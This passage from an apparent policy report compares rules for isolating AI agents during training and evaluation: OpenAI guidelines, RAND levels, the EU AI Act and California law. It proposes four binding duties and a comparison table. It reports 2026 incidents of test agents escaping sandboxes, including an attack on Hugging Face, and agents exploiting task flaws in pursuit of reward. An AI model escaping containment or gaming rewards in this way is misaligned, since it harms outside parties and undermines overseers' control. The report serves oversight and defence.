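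The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical guidelines. Developers should repeatedly use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandbox, the research infrastructure, the outer network boundary and every service the model could touch, including web caches. They should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, which reduces the number of agents that try to escape.

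Using an unfinished model to attack a sandbox is itself risky, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis before each such test. A developer could start with an isolated copy of the sandbox that holds nothing of value and move to the real one later.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The pledge would therefore have named people responsible for it, which Woodward found Irregular lacked.

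Under another guideline, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is too weak. It would not have paused the run of 20 September, because someone acknowledged that alert promptly. A rule that pauses the run until someone resolves the alert would have covered that case.

OpenAI's August rule is closer to this, but press accounts show how easily such a rule is distorted in retelling. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, while SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* presents the 30 minutes as the time for sending the alert. OpenAI's rule contains both periods. A standard would have to define when each time limit starts and what must be done to meet it.

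The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but by late October OpenAI had extended the idea to evaluations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that attack tests using large amounts of computing power are now part of the safety cases for both frontier training and evaluation. The results so far could support a claim that agents have no easy, hidden route to the internet, but not that they have no route at all.

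OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both groups are close to the company. An outside evaluator or a public body could judge the same documents with less stake in the outcome, but it would need access to sensitive details of the environment.

### Levels that rise with the danger

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft, each aimed at a more capable attacker than the last. The scale does not measure sandboxes, because a thief usually comes from outside the system, while an agent under test starts inside it. But its principle would carry over well. An evaluator could set the required isolation by the agent's ability, and the levels would then keep their meaning as the technology changes.

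*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets voluntary rules that tie safeguards to capability, but they leave a gap at the testing stage. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one must also have them during development. Testers often learn a model's level only by testing it. If they wait for the result before they strengthen the sandbox, the most dangerous run takes place in the weaker environment. It would be safer to assume before the test that a new model is one level above its predecessor.

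At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building a model that crosses one, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can monitor the model reliably. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

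Success at finding and exploiting software flaws is a more direct measure of what a sandbox must withstand than perplexity, which would be a poor guide. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

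### What the law adds

European law comes closest to regulating outside tests. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess them for dangerous abilities, test them against attacks and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", so a provider cannot determine from it whether a container is enough.

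A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. According to Hurel and colleagues, its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. The Code does not define appropriate access. As more evaluators receive such versions, more organisations will need sandboxes that can contain them.

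California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, requires companies that train frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to notify an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a test agent that breaks into another company and copies some data.

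Both laws are aimed mainly at developers, although outside evaluators ran many of the environments that failed in 2026. In practice, the laws also have limited effect inside a developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, applies to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases connected with models that get around oversight.

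### Binding minimum rules or flexible guidance

The main argument for binding rules is that the organisation running a test does not bear all of the harm. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents. Competition makes this worse because a cautious developer can fall behind its rivals, as OpenAI argues. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

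Voluntary commitments have had some effect. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop work that it cannot make sufficiently safe, and it paused in August and September. But each pause followed an incident, and another developer could have chosen differently. OpenAI's November proposal would share the burden of caution more fairly, although it leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

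The best argument for flexible guidance is how quickly good practice changed in 2026. OpenAI's August network design still allowed live web pages in individual cases, but by October the company had ended live internet access for all frontier training. A law based on the August design would have set a weaker standard, and some developers might have done no more than it required. Rules that name a technology also don't ensure that it is secure, since an unpatched virtual machine would satisfy a rule that requires virtual machines.

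These arguments apply to different kinds of rule, so legislators could make some duties binding and leave the technology to guidance. Four duties seem specific enough to enforce and general enough to last:

- Before each run, test from inside the sandbox every connection that is meant to be closed, and cancel the run if one is open.
- Have a named person approve any live internet access, with an approval that expires when a new model arrives.
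- Keep a stop control outside the sandbox, and regularly measure how long it takes to work.
- Notify outside victims within a fixed number of days.

Each duty addresses a failure from 2026: Irregular's environments had open connections, AISI's approval of internet access was outdated, OpenAI's automatic stop was faulty, and Google was late to confirm its case.

None of the proposed standards would reliably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began with a previously unknown flaw in a permitted service. Preventing that kind of escape takes repeated attack tests and a willingness to remove risky services. A fixed rule can require such tests, but it can hardly specify how strong the attacking model must be a year later. Safety cases are most useful here because the developer has to renew the argument for each model.

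Evaluators can also treat a minimum standard as all they need to do. Requiring a safety case on top of the minimum for the strongest models would reduce this risk. Smaller evaluators, which mostly test weaker or already released models, would face only the four duties, and they can automate much of the first and third.

Somebody also has to check compliance. The opinion piece in TechRadar points to nuclear power, where automatic controls at the reactor act first, operators on site act second, and a central body mainly audits the other two. The same order makes sense for evaluations, since no regulator could step in within minutes, but an auditor could ask to see the connection test results and trigger the stop control on a day it chooses.

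National rules could conflict, which matters because evaluators often work across borders. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards with shared definitions of good evidence and agreed minimums for technical safeguards. The four duties would be a modest starting point because they do not depend on a country's view of how fast AI should advance.

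### Which texts set which rules

The table lists the specific rules described in this section and the incident guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026. A dash means the text gives no specific rules.

| Text | Who must follow it | Isolation strength | Egress | Patch deadline | Monitoring | Outside testing | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's sandboxing protocol | Voluntary | Host axis | Network axis | – | – | – | – |
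| UK AISI's playbook | Voluntary | Matched to the risk | – | – | Audit of calls to models | – | – |
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | Voluntary | Score of 0–4 | Score of 0–4 | – | Score for logs, none for alert times | – | – |
| Access–Risk Matrix, Hurel and colleagues | Voluntary, or by contract | – | – | – | Watch for unusual access | Check the evaluator's security first | By contract, no set time |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | OpenAI, by its own choice | Repeated attack tests | Attack tests of every service | – | Live, with automatic pauses | – | – |
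| OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI, by its own choice | Virtual machines | No live internet in frontier training | – | All frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations | – | – |
| US agencies' incident guidance | Voluntary | – | Check allowlists before a restart | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act and its Code | Providers; the Code binds only signatories | "Adequate" cybersecurity | – | – | – | Access for independent evaluators | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
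| California's act | Frontier developers | – | – | – | – | – | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

None of the proposed standards sets a deadline for patching. Until one does, evaluators can use a deadline from general security practice, such as the three days that US federal agencies had in September to deal with a critical flaw in Artifactory.
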